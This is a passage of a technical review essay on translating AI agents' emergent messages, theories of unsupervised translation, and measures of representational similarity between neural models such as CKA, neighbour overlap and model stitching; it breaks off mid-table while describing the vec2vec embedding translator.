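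If the message for a photograph translated well in one training run, the message for the same photograph in another run was no more likely to translate well, even when both runs used the same game. Levy and colleagues conclude that each run creates its own protocol. The result is surprising, since one would expect messages about a plain photograph of a bus to be easy to translate in every protocol. Noise in the scores of single sentences may be hiding some agreement. Each protocol needed its own translator, which took about two days to train.

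### How much of a caption comes from the message?

A model trained on captions can write a plausible caption without receiving any message. Translation researchers call fluent output that is disconnected from the source a *hallucination*.

Two examples from the category game show how much the model's knowledge of English can add to a translation. The message 55 53 53 53 53 53 became "A herd of sheep grazing on a lush green field", and 44 53 53 53 53 53 became "Two men are playing a video game together." Both translations are close to the human captions, but the messages differ only in their first symbol. That symbol may well distinguish the two kinds of scene, but the grazing and the lush grass probably come from what the model learned from captions about sheep.

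Messages in the inter-category game had an average entropy of 7.7. If that figure is in bits, a message carried on average as much information as a choice among roughly 200 equally common messages. In all four games, at least 93 per cent of the messages sent in testing had also appeared in training. Translating such a protocol is more like compiling a phrasebook of typical scenes than learning a grammar, and a translator cannot recover details that the messages leave out.

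The comparison with untrained agents shows that the system needs messages with some regularity, but it doesn't show what score a fluent caption about the wrong photograph would get. None of the word sequences in the translations of the untrained agents' messages occurred in the training captions, and the translations' BLEU score was almost zero. Most ordinary captions share at least phrases like "on a" with one another, so the system was probably not writing ordinary captions for these messages.

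In a better check that does not involve English, Levy and colleagues took photographs with a single labelled concept and predicted the type of object from the message alone, by choosing the type that most often went with that message. Across 12 types, this method had an F1 score of 0.643, where 1 would mean no errors. For 67 per cent of messages, more than half of the photographs belonged to a single broad group, such as animals, but only 23 per cent of messages had more than nine-tenths of their photographs in one group. This is good evidence that the messages carry information about objects, because it does not depend on a language model's guesses.

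The most useful missing control would be to score each translation against the captions of a different photograph. The translations would be just as fluent, so the score would show how much of BLEU comes from writing typical captions. People could also read a translation and try to pick the target out of the ten photographs, much as the model listener did for Andreas and colleagues. Levy and colleagues propose a related test for future work, in which the receiver judges a message that has been translated into English and back. That would show whether details survive translation, but a translator that consistently swaps "bus" and "train" in both directions would pass.

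Researchers could also measure how much the translator uses the message it is translating. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) provoked hallucinations in a system for human languages and found that the system largely ignored the source sentence when it hallucinated. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) found a similar pattern in sign-language translation, where systems that relied less on the video hallucinated more. Levy and colleagues don't report this measurement, but it could show which words in "a laptop and a mouse" depended on the message.

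*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a way to evaluate translators without reference translations. The system translates a conversation one turn at a time, and the researcher checks whether the translations make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. If the translator invents each turn separately, the original order should make no more sense than a shuffled one. In trials on human languages with little data and on constructed languages, the results correlated highly with a standard score based on reference translations. The test doesn't suit Levy and colleagues' games, in which each message stands alone, but it could work for agents that hold longer exchanges.

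Another limitation is that the sender and receiver shared an image network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into named categories. The agents' visual features were therefore adapted to human categories before they sent any messages, which probably made messages about those categories more likely. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how far their results generalise. They also chose the number of symbols and the message length that worked best in preliminary experiments. A harder test would use agents that learn to see separately and without human labels.

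### Ruling out implausible translations

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines why translation might be possible without paired examples, with sperm whales in mind. It defines the right translation as the one that a hypothetical mermaid, fluent in both English and whale communication, would give.

The learner in their theory has source texts x₁, …, xₘ and a set Θ of candidate translators. It also has a *prior* ρ, which gives each English text a probability according to how plausible it is as a translation. It chooses the translator f that minimises

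Σ log [1 / ρ(f(xᵢ))]

and so makes the translations most plausible as a whole. A small puzzle from the theory, with Welsh as the unknown language, shows how this can work. The prior accepts four English sentences: "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small shrimp-like animals). There are three Welsh sentences, each starting with *bwytaodd*, which presumably means "eat" because it is in all of them. The three Welsh nouns can stand for the four English ones in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways.

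| Welsh sentence | What it establishes | Translators left |
|---|---|---|
| *bwytaodd siarc siarc* | *siarc* is shark, the only animal that eats its own kind | 6 |
| *bwytaodd siarc eog* | *eog* is salmon, the only other thing sharks eat | 2 |
| *bwytaodd eog bennog* | *bennog* is herring | 1 |

Without the first sentence, two translators would remain possible, because shark–salmon–herring and salmon–herring–mysidacea are both chains in which each animal eats the next. A richer language can therefore be easier to translate, since each additional sentence about the same few words gives a wrong translator another chance to produce something implausible.

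Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version for randomly generated networks of facts. With at least 99 per cent probability, the share of wrongly translated texts is at most on the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

where n is the number of things English has words for, r is the number in the source language, and m is the number of source texts. The average number of facts per thing is d, and α measures how far the two languages agree on the facts, from 0 for no relation to 1 for full agreement. The second term shrinks as the learner collects more texts, but the first doesn't. Doubling d halves the first term and halving α quadruples it, so a complex language can make up for limited common ground.

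The other model assumes only that a share α of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages, like "I died 3 times tomorrow", and makes no assumptions about grammar. Each mistranslation then has at least roughly an α chance of being nonsense, which would expose the translator. If α is 0.1, a translator that gets 100 texts wrong has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of escaping detection, or about 1 in 38,000. Among a million such translators, about 27 would escape. With 200 wrong texts each, probably none would. The number of texts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate translators, so it helps if the translator is simple compared with the language.

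Consistent mistakes in translation are harder to catch, but Goldwasser and colleagues argue that they will eventually contradict something. They imagine a translator that works on one paragraph at a time and translates "reef" as "ocean basin". GPT-3, a 2020 language model, assigned "I just returned from the ocean basin" about the same probability as a similar opening about a reef. When the next paragraph mentioned sea turtles at the reef, the version that opened with the basin was about 10,000 times less probable than the one that said "reef" throughout. A version that said "ocean basin" in both paragraphs was still about 1,000 times less probable, presumably because sea turtles don't live deep in an ocean basin.

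These results are about whether the texts contain enough information to identify the translator, but finding it might still take too much computation. Goldwasser and colleagues also admit that two beings might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural, as with Alice and Bob's swapped words for left and right.

### When the prior lacks the right concepts

The prior must reflect facts as well as grammar. GPT-3 rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father", and this kind of knowledge exposes wrong translations. The prior must also assign enough probability to true translations, however unusual they are as English. Whales don't discuss smartphones, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adapting a language model with a description of the animals. Where English has no suitable word, even a translator fluent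 in both languages might have to write "(something about echolocation)".

A prior learned from photo captions may fail this requirement for artificial agents. In the category game, where every candidate shows a giraffe, Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents rely on camera angle, background or object size. Captions rarely mention camera angle, so the prior strongly favors translations about something else. The same system would probably also translate the messages of Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents into captions full of nouns, even though those agents may have compared only shallow visual properties.

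The main theorems also assume that different source texts always have different translations and that translation loses no information. A six-symbol message carries much less information than a caption, so a system that must write a full caption has to add details that the message doesn't contain. Isolated messages also contain few of the links between facts that the theory relies on. These mismatches may explain why the supercategory game had the lowest BLEU score of the four, even though its messages were the most varied and the theory predicts that complexity helps.

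Rule extraction avoids invented details because it doesn't generate sentences. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) group messages by a known property of the image, such as a shape, and look for positions where the symbol never changes within a group. They discard positions where the symbol is the same in all messages. In one set of experiments, the images showed two simple shapes, and each message had ten symbols, seven of which never changed. The remaining three gave readable rules. For example, the symbol 10 in all three positions meant that both shapes were filled in but different from each other.

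These rules are usable, but the agents communicated poorly, choosing the right image only 24 to 36 per cent of the time in the experiments with shapes. On photographs they were right about 95 per cent of the time, but their messages were harder to break down. For one sender, a whole message tended to stand for a single property, such as skateboarding. The method also needs labels for every property it looks for, so it can't discover a concept that nobody has listed. But it can show that a property is missing from the messages. In the shape experiment with the readable rules, no message carried any information about the shapes' relative positions, whereas a translator trained on captions might still have written that one was above the other.

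## Do systems trained apart end up with similar representations?

Translating from unmatched text works only if the two sides broadly agree about the world. Goldwasser and colleagues represent this agreement as a number, α, in their theory, but nobody knows its value for an unknown protocol. Agreement is easier to measure inside the systems, by giving both the same inputs and comparing their representations. Two systems that arrange the inputs in similar ways have common ground without either having adopted the other's concepts. Li and Ni's copies of one image classifier had such common ground. It is less obvious that systems with different designs and training data would agree, or that an image model would agree with a text model.

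### Meaning as a position in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland identified the content of a concept with its position in a network's activation space, whose coordinates are the activity levels of the network's units. *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese study of his theory, gives the example of a network that recognises faces, whose activation space serves as its conceptual framework for faces. Training places a prototype, or typical example, of each category in the space. Someone who sees what looks like string sticking out of a bush and realises that it is a mouse's tail has activated the "mouse" prototype. On this view, two people or machines share a concept if it has the same position in both their spaces.

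Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that differently built networks share no dimensions. If one network has ten units in its middle layer and another has twenty, a position is a list of ten numbers in the first and twenty in the second, so it is unclear what "the same position" could mean. Even if the networks had the same number of units, someone would have to say which axis of one space matches which axis of the other, and that looks like the original question about sameness of meaning. Fodor and Lepore also raised what *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* calls the collateral information problem, which arises because people have different histories. Someone who grew up with dogs and someone who was bitten by one may well place dogs differently, and a theory based on position has no obvious way to separate what "dog" means from what each person believes about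 dogs.

In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell trained several networks on the same categorisation task, with different input encodings and different numbers of hidden units. They compared the distances between activations within each network instead of the activations themselves. This comparison needs no shared axes, because the distance between the activations for a cat and a dog is a single number however many dimensions the space has. They found that the networks arranged the inputs similarly.

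This answers the objection about dimensions well. It is a weaker answer to the collateral information problem, because different histories can change distances as well as positions. The networks had also learned the same categories from the same task, which made agreement more likely.

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) doubt that similarity would be enough even if someone could measure it. They point out that being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true of a comatose Nixon. They also argue that similar words don't reliably combine into similar sentences, so a dictionary of near-synonyms can't guarantee good translations of whole sentences. Belief matching has a weaker standard, since it uses the closest message available even when the two aren't synonyms.

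### Three measures and five items

Neuroscientists had a similar problem when they compared computer models with brains, because a model's units are difficult to match to the channels of a brain recording. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) describes this difficulty and a method, RSA, that avoids it in much the same way as Laakso and Cottrell did. The researcher measures how differently each system represents every pair of inputs, then checks how well the two sets of measurements agree, for instance by correlating them.

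*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. After subtracting the average vector, the researcher computes the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives one square table per system. CKA is then

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where K_A and K_B are the two tables, ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if either system rotates or rescales its space.

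*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* ignores the size of distances and looks only at which inputs are closest. For each of n inputs, the researcher finds the k nearest neighbours in both systems and counts how many appear in both lists:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of input i's neighbours in system A. Suppose k is 2, and system A places five items on a plane while system B places them on a line.

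| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | (1, 0) | 1 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| horse | (0, 2) | 4 | cat, dog | truck, dog | 1 |
| truck | (6, 1) | 6 | car, dog | horse, car | 1 |
| car | (6, 0) | 9 | truck, dog | truck, horse | 1 |

Seven of the ten neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.7. RSA, using an ordinary correlation of the ten distances, gives 0.60, and CKA gives 0.72. The scores differ because the measures respond to different properties of the representations. For example, if truck and car were at (600, 1) and (600, 0) in A, vehicles and animals would be about a hundred times as far apart, but every neighbour list would be the same, so the overlap would still be 0.7.

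An overlap of 0.7 is also less impressive than it sounds, since chance alone would give 0.5. If someone shuffled the items in B at random, each item's two neighbours in A would still match half of its neighbours in B on average, because there are only four other items to choose from. With k neighbours and n items, the chance level is k/(n − 1).

Many more measures exist. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods" and notes that it is still unclear what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

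### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models' representations converge as the models become larger and more capable, even when their designs, training data and kinds of input differ. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive reflect a deeper reality.

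Their best-known test compares vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures with matching texts from WIT, a collection drawn from Wikipedia. Each vision model processes the pictures and each language model the texts. A program computes the overlap between each picture's ten nearest neighbours and those of its text for every pair of layers, then keeps the highest score. Language models that performed better at language tasks shared more neighbours with the vision models.

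Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, so broad training narrows the range a model can end up with. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation available. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the range further. All three reasons rest on the idea that pictures and texts come from the same world. In the idealised version of the theory, every model ends up with the same distance between any two items.

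Some of the agreement between pictures and text arises because human captions and category names had already shaped some of the vision models in this test, which include CLIP and others trained on ImageNet. Agreement with a language model is stronger evidence of similar representations when it comes from the models in the test that learned from images alone.

From the beginning, the evidence for convergence depended on the measure used. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, quote Huh and colleagues as finding only "a very weak trend" with CKA. The evidence therefore came mainly from neighbour overlap, which does not measure most of the distances that the idealised learners would share.

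### How much similarity arises by chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) report in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores without having more similar representations.

Width, the number of dimensions in a representation, can raise CKA even when two systems are unrelated. In a limited sample, any feature of one system will correlate slightly with any feature of the other. CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, so positive and negative ones don't cancel out. With standardised features and n inputs, each square averages 1/(n − 1) by chance, and there is one square for each pair of features, so the total grows with the width of both models. Two tables of random numbers with 1,024 rows (inputs) and 8,192 columns (features) would have a CKA of about 0.89. The effect is smaller for real representations, which vary in far fewer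 independent directions, but it still raises the scores of wide models. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width, and is only about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

Depth also tends to raise the best similarity score between two models' layers, because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 scores is likely to be above average even if all the scores are noise.

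Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a procedure that works for any measure:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the texts so that each picture has a random partner, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat this, for example 200 times, and find the threshold that only about 5 per cent of the results exceed.
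5. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by 1 minus the threshold. Scores below the threshold become 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

The correction can change which of two models scores higher. If a small model has a score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.2, its calibrated score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A large model with a score of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5 has a calibrated score of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

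Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and texts with 204 pairs of models and measured how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's ability. One of their measures was Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
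|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

According to the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things, models converge on which inputs are near each other. In the study that proposed it, models showed little sign of converging on the overall geometry, and they didn't agree on the distances to nearby inputs either. A comparison of video models with language models had a similar outcome.

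A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so the global trend shrank but did not disappear. The result does not undermine the main evidence of Huh and colleagues, which was about neighbours, but it does weaken the inference from shared neighbours to a shared geometry.

### Can calibration hide a real trend?

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that the calibration itself could have removed the trend in CKA. Their argument starts from a formula for the average CKA after shuffling m inputs:

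chance level of CKA = √(PR_A × PR_B) / (m − 1)

PR, the participation ratio, measures a representation's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions it varies in. A representation that varies equally in five directions has a PR of 5. In the five-item example, A has a PR of about 1.16 because most of its variation separates animals from vehicles, and B has a PR of 1 because its points all lie on a line. The chance level is (√1.16)/4, or about 0.27.

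The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level in every layer of every model. The chance level of CKA is higher in layers with a higher effective dimension.
2. The raw score comes from the two layers that match best. The threshold comes from shuffled data, where the highest score usually belongs to the layers with the highest chance level, and these may be different layers.
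3. In a family of models, the highest chance level can grow faster with size than the best match does.
4. Calibration then removes or reverses the trend, even if the best-matching layers have become more similar.

In the numerical example above, suppose the large model's threshold of 0.5 comes from a layer that wasn't used for its score of 0.7, and the layers that were used have a threshold of only 0.2. With that lower threshold, the large model would get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, more than the small model's 0.5.

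Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, comparing each with the same set of vision models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score, where 1 means the score always rises with size and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
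| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, but not in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. The trends in neighbour overlap changed by 0.06 or less in every family. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

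Their explanation is convincing as a warning about the method, but the evidence has gaps. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the sign of the LLaMA-1 trend, and the calibrated trend came out at −0.88. A threshold from the wrong layers therefore can't be the full explanation.

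Another of their results is a problem for everyone in the dispute, because the direction of both trends in the BLOOMZ family depended on a routine choice about how to prepare the data. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. With clipping, and after subtracting the chance level, the trends at a fixed middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92, so even the neighbour trend, which has held up well under calibration, reversed.

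### Shared neighbours at different scales

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global similarity may be the wrong one. Neighbour overlap is local and records only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. If the two measures give different results, the cause could be either the local-global difference or CKA's use of numerical similarities.

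To separate them, You and colleagues built a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the five-item example, A's tree links cat–dog, truck–car, cat–horse and dog–car, while B's links each item to the next one on the line. Two of the four links match. You and colleagues found that this overlap also grew with model capacity after calibration. When they gave less credit to matches whose lengths differed, the trend weakened for both trees and neighbours. They conclude that models converge on relations at both scales and much less on distances.

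A spanning tree is still partly local, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Both matching links in the example are of this kind, as were about 88 per cent of the matching links that Shi and colleagues found between vision and language models. The remaining links, which hold the larger groups together, matched more often than chance, but there was no clear evidence that they matched more in larger models.

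Models could share relations but not distances if they learn the same attributes and weight them differently. Bangachev and colleagues propose that each object has a small set of attributes, such as being an animal or having fur, and that models represent an object roughly as a weighted sum of directions for its attributes. Objects that share many attributes would then be close together in any good model, but their exact distance would depend on how the model weights each attribute. To support this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation into a few active features, and found that these features were often more similar across models than the original vectors. Models also agreed more about common words than rare ones, which would be expected if scarce data made their representations noisy.

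Models may also agree on broad neighbourhoods rather than on exact nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues describe another critique, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026), which found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger collections unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grows too. In a larger collection, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it and harder to tell apart. In Shi and colleagues' own test on MS-COCO photographs, the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 photographs to 0.0085 with 16,384, or fewer than one shared neighbour for every ten photographs. That is still about 14 times the chance level, compared with about twice for the small collection, so the models do agree to some extent. They might both place a photograph of a giraffe near other giraffe photographs but disagree about which ones are nearest.

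The overlap between copies of the Pythia language model trained from different random seeds hardly changed with the size of the collection. Models with the same design and kind of training data seem to share fine detail as well as rough groupings.

### Similarity before any training

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) reported that language models can be more alike before training than after it. The study compared 14 models from several families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for models with the same designs but random weights. Neighbour overlap was also lower for trained models, at 0.435 compared with 0.592.

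Width alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the chance level for the neighbour figures, with five neighbours, is below 0.01. Most of these models are variations on the transformer, and Usama and Chang argue that this shared design makes them process text similarly from the start, and that training then makes them less similar. The choice of problems may also have contributed, because they came from four benchmarks with different formats, and even an untrained network might separate texts by length or repeated wording.

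In other comparisons from the same study, trained models had a CKA of 0.83 to 0.90, depending on the difficulty of the problems. The figure for random models falls within that range, so the direction of the gap may depend on which layers and problems are averaged. The study still gives a good reason to compare trained language models with untrained ones, as well as with shuffled data, before attributing the similarity between trained models to what they have learned.

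Shared design is a weaker explanation for agreement between vision and language models. A vision model receives only pixels and a language model only words, so they would have to learn most of any match between their representations of a photograph and its caption.

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found that similarity varied with design, this time in world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. They trained identical prediction networks on top of different frozen image encoders. When the encoders were transformers, the predictors' neighbour overlap with a reference model that also used a transformer encoder tended to rise during training. With a ResNet, an older convolutional design, it stayed low. But the ResNet version was also much worse at some tasks, succeeding in 26 per cent of attempts at pushing an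 object into place, against 90 per cent for the reference model. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that weaker models will agree less, so this comparison can't separate the effect of design from the effect of ability.

### Similar arrangements with different contents and uses

Two systems can group the same inputs together for different reasons. If every photograph of a dog in a collection also shows grass, one model may group those photographs because of the dogs and another because of the grass, and any of the similarity measures could still give a high score. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that this can lead researchers who use RSA to wrong conclusions about mechanisms, and suggest that such mistakes might explain contradictory findings about how closely neural networks resemble primate vision.

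Philosophers have a more general version of this worry. If a horse in bad light triggers the same internal state as a dog, it is hard to say why the state means "dog" rather than "dog or badly lit horse". In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply this puzzle, which comes from Fodor, to the Platonic hypothesis. Two models could share both the state and the confusion, so their similarity doesn't settle what the state represents. They suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. If it reliably helps the system deal with dogs but leads to failures with horses, that is a reason to say it represents dogs.

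Usama and Chang's results suggest that language models can represent a problem similarly at first and then process it differently. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, from the model's internal state, whether its answer would be correct. Similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Models were also more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Each of these groups contained little more than 200 problems, so chance probably inflated both scores, but neighbour overlap was also higher for the problems that most models got wrong.

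They also looked for information that models share but don't use. A classifier trained to predict when one model would answer correctly was right 66 per cent of the time on other models, though always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. Removing the corresponding part of a model's representation changed 1.5 per cent of its answers in one test and 5.5 per cent in another. This is weaker evidence, because the classifier may not have found much information to remove.

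Small differences can matter to a system that has to act. Fodor and Lepore give the example of two landscapes that are alike except that one contains a tiger. Almost any overall measure would score them as similar, but an animal that treated them alike could be killed. Whether a difference matters depends on what the system needs to do, and an average over all inputs and dimensions can't take that into account.

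A more direct test of whether one model can use another's representations is to combine parts of both and see whether the result still works. Li and colleagues did this with their world models, joining layers from two predictors and training only a small adapter between them. Several of the combined models could still plan successfully. The adapter may explain part of this success, but the second model's layers could at least use what the first had represented.

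## How are one model's vectors converted into another's?

The small adapter that Li and colleagues trained between two world models converts one model's vectors into vectors that the other can use. Researchers have built such converters with very different amounts of paired data. Some use a whole labelled dataset, others use a few hundred inputs that both models have processed, and since 2025 several methods have translated text embeddings without any pairs. The fewer pairs a method has, the more it relies on the two models arranging their inputs in similar ways, so its success is better evidence that they do.

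### Joining two networks with a trained layer

In model stitching, researchers cut two trained networks in the middle and join the first half of one to the second half of the other with a small new layer. They train only this layer, called the stitch. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) scores the stitched network by its stitching penalty, which is its error minus the error of the intact network that supplied the second half. If the penalty is zero, the first network's representation can replace the second's without increasing the error.

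A powerful stitch could learn the task by itself, so Bansal and colleagues used only a linear map. When they joined an untrained network to a trained one, accuracy fell sharply, especially in later layers. Joining two trained networks lowered accuracy much less, by at most about 3 percentage points for image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and by about 5 when one network had learned from labelled images and the other from unlabelled ones. A stitch can also discard numbers that carry no information, whereas appending 1,000 random numbers to every vector would lower the CKA score.

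However, a stitch trained on the task need not reproduce the vectors that the second network would have computed, because any vector that leads to the right answer will do. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues found in *Model Stitching* (2023) that stitches in small networks could reach high accuracy even between layers that were far apart, if the sending layer came later in its network than the receiving layer did in its own.

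Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched the layers of a network to one another and checked whether each layer matched itself best, as it ought to under any measure of similarity. It did so in only 63.75 per cent of cases for a ResNet-18 and 24.17 per cent for a small vision transformer. Every stitch had started from a solution that passed this test, so training on the task must have caused the failures. They argue that this training produces vectors that happen to give correct answers but are unlike any the receiving layers normally get.

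Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) took this much further in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. One of their networks had learned to recognise handwritten greyscale digits with 99.0 per cent accuracy. Another had learned to name the colour of plain squares, which came in ten colours, one per class. They joined the colour network to the digit network, trained the stitch on the coloured squares, and got 100 per cent accuracy. The squares contained no digits, so the first half of the joined network can't have represented any. The stitch still worked when Smith and colleagues replaced that half with ten clusters of random noise, one per class.

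A linear layer can do this because the digit network outputs "7" for a whole region of vectors. If the first half produces ten well-separated clusters, the layer only has to move each cluster into the right region, whatever the clusters represent. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026) attributes the problem to ordinary stitching, which doesn't account for what each model ignores, such as colour for one network and shape for the other.

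Direct matching is safer. It fits the layer to the receiving network's own vectors, by minimising

Σ ‖Maᵢ + c − bᵢ‖²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two networks' vectors for input i, M is a table of weights and c a list of constants. This needs paired data but no labels. Balogh and Jelasity used 100 images, and by this method every layer was most similar to itself. Between separately trained ResNets, the size of the remaining mismatch identified the corresponding layer 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 35.3 per cent for stitches trained on the task. Both methods did badly on the vision transformer, at 25.2 and 10.0 per cent.

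The number of pairs needed depends on the number of dimensions. In the rotation example, a linear map without constants has four weights, and two pairs, the cat and the dog, are enough to determine them. The resulting map sends A's truck at (−2, −1) to (1, −2), its position in B. Many text embeddings have 768 dimensions, and a linear map between two such spaces takes 768 pairs to determine unless something else narrows the choice.

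### Describing an item by its similarity to anchors

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* introduced a method with no map to fit. The researcher picks some inputs that both models have processed, called anchors, and replaces every vector with a list of its similarities to them:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

Here a₁ to aₖ are the anchors' vectors in the same model, and cos is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With the dog and the truck as anchors, the cat gets the same description in both systems:

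| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the cat | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Anchor 1, the dog | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Anchor 2, the truck | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Cosine of cat and dog | (6 + 2) / (√10 × √8) = 0.89 | (2 + 6) / (√10 × √8) = 0.89 |
| Cosine of cat and truck | (−6 − 1) / (√10 × √5) = −0.99 | (−1 − 6) / (√10 × √5) = −0.99 |

A rotation changes neither the lengths of vectors nor their dot products, so the cosines stay the same however far B's space is rotated. Doubling every vector doesn't change the cosines either, because the lengths cancel out. But shifting the whole space does change them. If B added 5 to every first coordinate, the cat's description would change from (0.89, −0.99) to (1.00, 0.57), so the vectors need to be centred around zero, which many networks do anyway. The method also works less well the more the two spaces differ in ways other than rotation,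 reflection or scale.

The same study tried this on FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors that were trained on different text and share about 20,000 words. With 300 random words as anchors, the average cosine between a word's vectors in the two sets rose from 0.01 to 0.86. A word's nearest match was usually the word itself, but only about half of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets.

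A classifier or decoder trained on one encoder's relative representations can also take those of another encoder, without a trained connecting layer. In one experiment, an encoder trained on ImageNet worked with a decoder trained on a different image collection. The anchors don't have to be identical inputs. In another experiment, they were matching Amazon reviews in two languages. The method is "zero-shot" in that sense of needing no connecting layer, but it still needs pairs of corresponding inputs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* explicitly treats a correspondence between data in the two spaces as the condition for aligning them.

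### Translating with no pairs at all

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, imagine someone who has a database of text embeddings but neither the texts nor the model that produced them. This person can embed their own texts with a different model, but has no text embedded by both models, and so no anchors for fitting a map. Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, relies on a stronger form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which text models share enough structure for a program to learn the translation from unpaired vectors.

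The translator has an *input adapter* for each model, a small network that maps the model's vectors into a shared space. A network common to both models processes the vectors there, and an *output adapter* for each model maps the result into that model's own vector space. To translate a vector from model 1 to model 2, the translator applies model 1's input adapter, the common network and model 2's output adapter. If it applies model 1's output adapter instead, the vector should come out unchanged.

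Training combines four losses. In the table, F₁ translates from model 1 to model 2, F₂ translates back, and R₁ maps a vector from model 1 into the shared space and back. Corresponding terms apply to vectors from model 2.

| Loss | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | vectors that a discriminator, a network trained to spot the difference, can tell apart from real ones or trace to their model | makes translations look like the target model's vectors, and mixes both models' vectors in the shared space |
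| Reconstruction | ‖R₁(x) − x‖² | keeps the adapters from losing information |
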